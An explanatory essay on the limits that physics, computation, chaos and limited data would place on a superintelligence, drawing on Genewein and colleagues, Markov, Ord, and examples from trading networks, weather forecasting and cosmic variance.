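In their report for Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. By their standard, a superintelligence must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, Landauer's limit, Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound |
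| Real time | Experiments on weather, living things or societies that no computer can simulate precisely enough |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and making the others takes time and resources |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements, which limit prediction and control |
| Complexity theory | Problems that may take too long to solve in the worst case |
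| Logic | Gödel's theorem and the halting problem |

Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air illustrates the difficulty. People have raised its concentration from about 280 parts per million to about 425, adding roughly 1,100 billion tonnes. The thermodynamic minimum for separating a tonne from air is about 0.44 gigajoules, so removing everything people have added would take at least about 500 exajoules, less than the world's energy supply for 2025. The oceans would release some of the carbon they have absorbed, which might double the total. Physics allows the removal, but real equipment uses many times the minimum energy, and somebody would have to build it and pay for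 it.

The time that trials take sets a minimum delay for any cure for ageing, but we can't infer from it whether a cure exists. Chaos would probably stop a simulated brain from matching one person's exact thoughts for long, but it probably wouldn't stop the simulation from thinking in much the same way as that person.

Biodiversity is the one example where a limit can give a definite answer. If no DNA from an extinct species survives, and its living relatives don't carry the missing genes, no computer can work out its exact genome. But that answer also depends on which samples survive, and we can't learn that from the table.

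These limits show that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, but they don't show how far it could surpass human experts, who work under all the same limits.

### Why certain limits tend to be distant

A limit is certain only if it covers every machine that anyone could build, so it has to be at least as high as the best of them could reach. The most certain limits therefore tend to be the least relevant to the machines people will actually build. Assumptions about what those machines will be like can lower the limit, but any of them could turn out to be false.

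Forecasts of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, follow this pattern. Markov cites two calculations from fundamental physics that allowed the doubling to continue for 150 and 600 years, or 23 and 90 orders of magnitude. The chip industry's own forecast at the time was only 10 to 20 years, or up to three orders of magnitude. That forecast depended on technology and costs that could change, but only it could affect a chipmaker's plans. Markov concludes that "reasonably tight limits are rare".

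Ord lists several ceilings at which an intelligence explosion might stop. The furthest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose an unfair game. The next is the most intelligence that the available resources could support. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so using them all might add 11 orders of magnitude of energy, but spreading to them would be slow. The explosion might stop sooner, at the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or the most that AI can learn from its training data. Flaws in the AI that starts the explosion could stop it even earlier.

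Ord warns that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the furthest limit, and then reason as if the resulting AI were perfectly rational. Nearer limits matter more for the next few decades, but nobody knows exactly where they are, and new chips, algorithms or data could raise them.

The minimum time for each round of improvement is also uncertain, and it could slow AI progress before AI reached any ceiling. Ord's examples range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest rounds change only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

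### Limits that are both firm and close

The trade-off can disappear when a limit applies directly to an outcome, such as the arrival of a message, rather than to a resource such as energy, because nobody then has to guess how much ability the resource provides.

Financial traders send prices between Chicago and New Jersey by radio because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre. The data centres of two major exchanges are 1,186 kilometres apart, so a message needs at least 3.955 milliseconds. Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020), in *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks*, worked out the routes from public radio licences. Not counting delays at the radio towers, the best time fell from 4.00 milliseconds in 2013 to 3.962 in 2020, which is about seven millionths of a second, or 0.2 per cent, above the minimum.

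The speed of light can decide a contest between AIs. Suppose a price changes in New Jersey, and an AI there takes three milliseconds to place an order. An AI in Chicago can't learn of the change in that time, however fast it thinks, but its owner could run it on a rented computer in New Jersey instead.

The speed of signals also gives Markov his one example of a reasonably tight limit on computing, a result that Fisher published in 1988. In $t$ steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to $t$. On a flat surface, the number of these processors grows as $t^2$. Each performs at most $t$ steps, so the total work that can affect the answer grows as $t^3$. If a calculation takes $T$ steps on one processor and no method needs less work, then spreading it over any number of processors in $d$ dimensions still takes at least about

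$$T^{1/(d+1)}$$

steps. Ignoring constant factors, a calculation of a trillion steps needs at least 10,000 on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. Markov notes that communication already limits many parallel computations.

Chaos produces close limits for a different reason. Even an enormous improvement in measurement extends a forecast only a little. By a standard measure of accuracy, the AI weather forecasts tested in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) stay useful for about nine days. Vonich and Hakim cite estimates of the ultimate limit that range from about two weeks to just over three. By the same measure, their reconstructions, which used knowledge of the later weather, stayed useful for 27.5 days. Even if forecasters could match that in advance, they would gain only about a factor of three, or half an order of magnitude.

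We can be much more certain that a forecast horizon exists than of how long it is, and estimates based on chaos can be badly wrong. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of records. But AI models trained on about 40 years of records now rival the best physics-based forecasts. The estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how weather changes, and can apply what they learn in one region to another.

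Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that leaving out detail also helps. Small, fast features such as individual clouds make errors grow quickly, and AI models learn their average effect without tracking each one. When the team trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere, the network given every detail forecast about seven times worse than the one given only large, slow changes. So the figure of $10^{30}$ years was a limit on one method of forecasting.

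Astronomers face a limit that comes from having only one universe to observe. They study the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from the early universe whose temperature varies slightly across the sky. Theories predict the average strength of these variations at each angular scale, which astronomers label $\ell$, with larger numbers for smaller patches of sky. Our sky supplies only $2\ell + 1$ independent numbers at each scale. Even a perfect telescope therefore leaves a relative uncertainty, called cosmic variance, of

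$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2\ell + 1}}$$

The uncertainty is 63 per cent at $\ell = 2$, where there are five numbers, and 2.5 per cent at $\ell = 1{,}600$. According to *Searching for a message in the angular power spectrum* (2020), the Planck satellite was already more sensitive than this limit required up to about $\ell = 1{,}600$. Our galaxy blocked its view of about a third of the sky, but seeing that third as well would reduce the uncertainty by only about a fifth.

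*Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology* explains that astronomers' observations can't distinguish between two theories if both predict ranges that include those observations. A superintelligence with the same data would have to choose between them on other grounds, as with the falling apple.

It could also look for different data. The COBE satellite measured the radiation well only up to about $\ell = 20$, where cosmic variance is large. *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)* (2026) explains that the decisive test was at smaller angular scales, where cosmic variance is small and the competing theories made very different predictions. COBE's images were too blurred to show those scales, so astronomers needed a sharper telescope.
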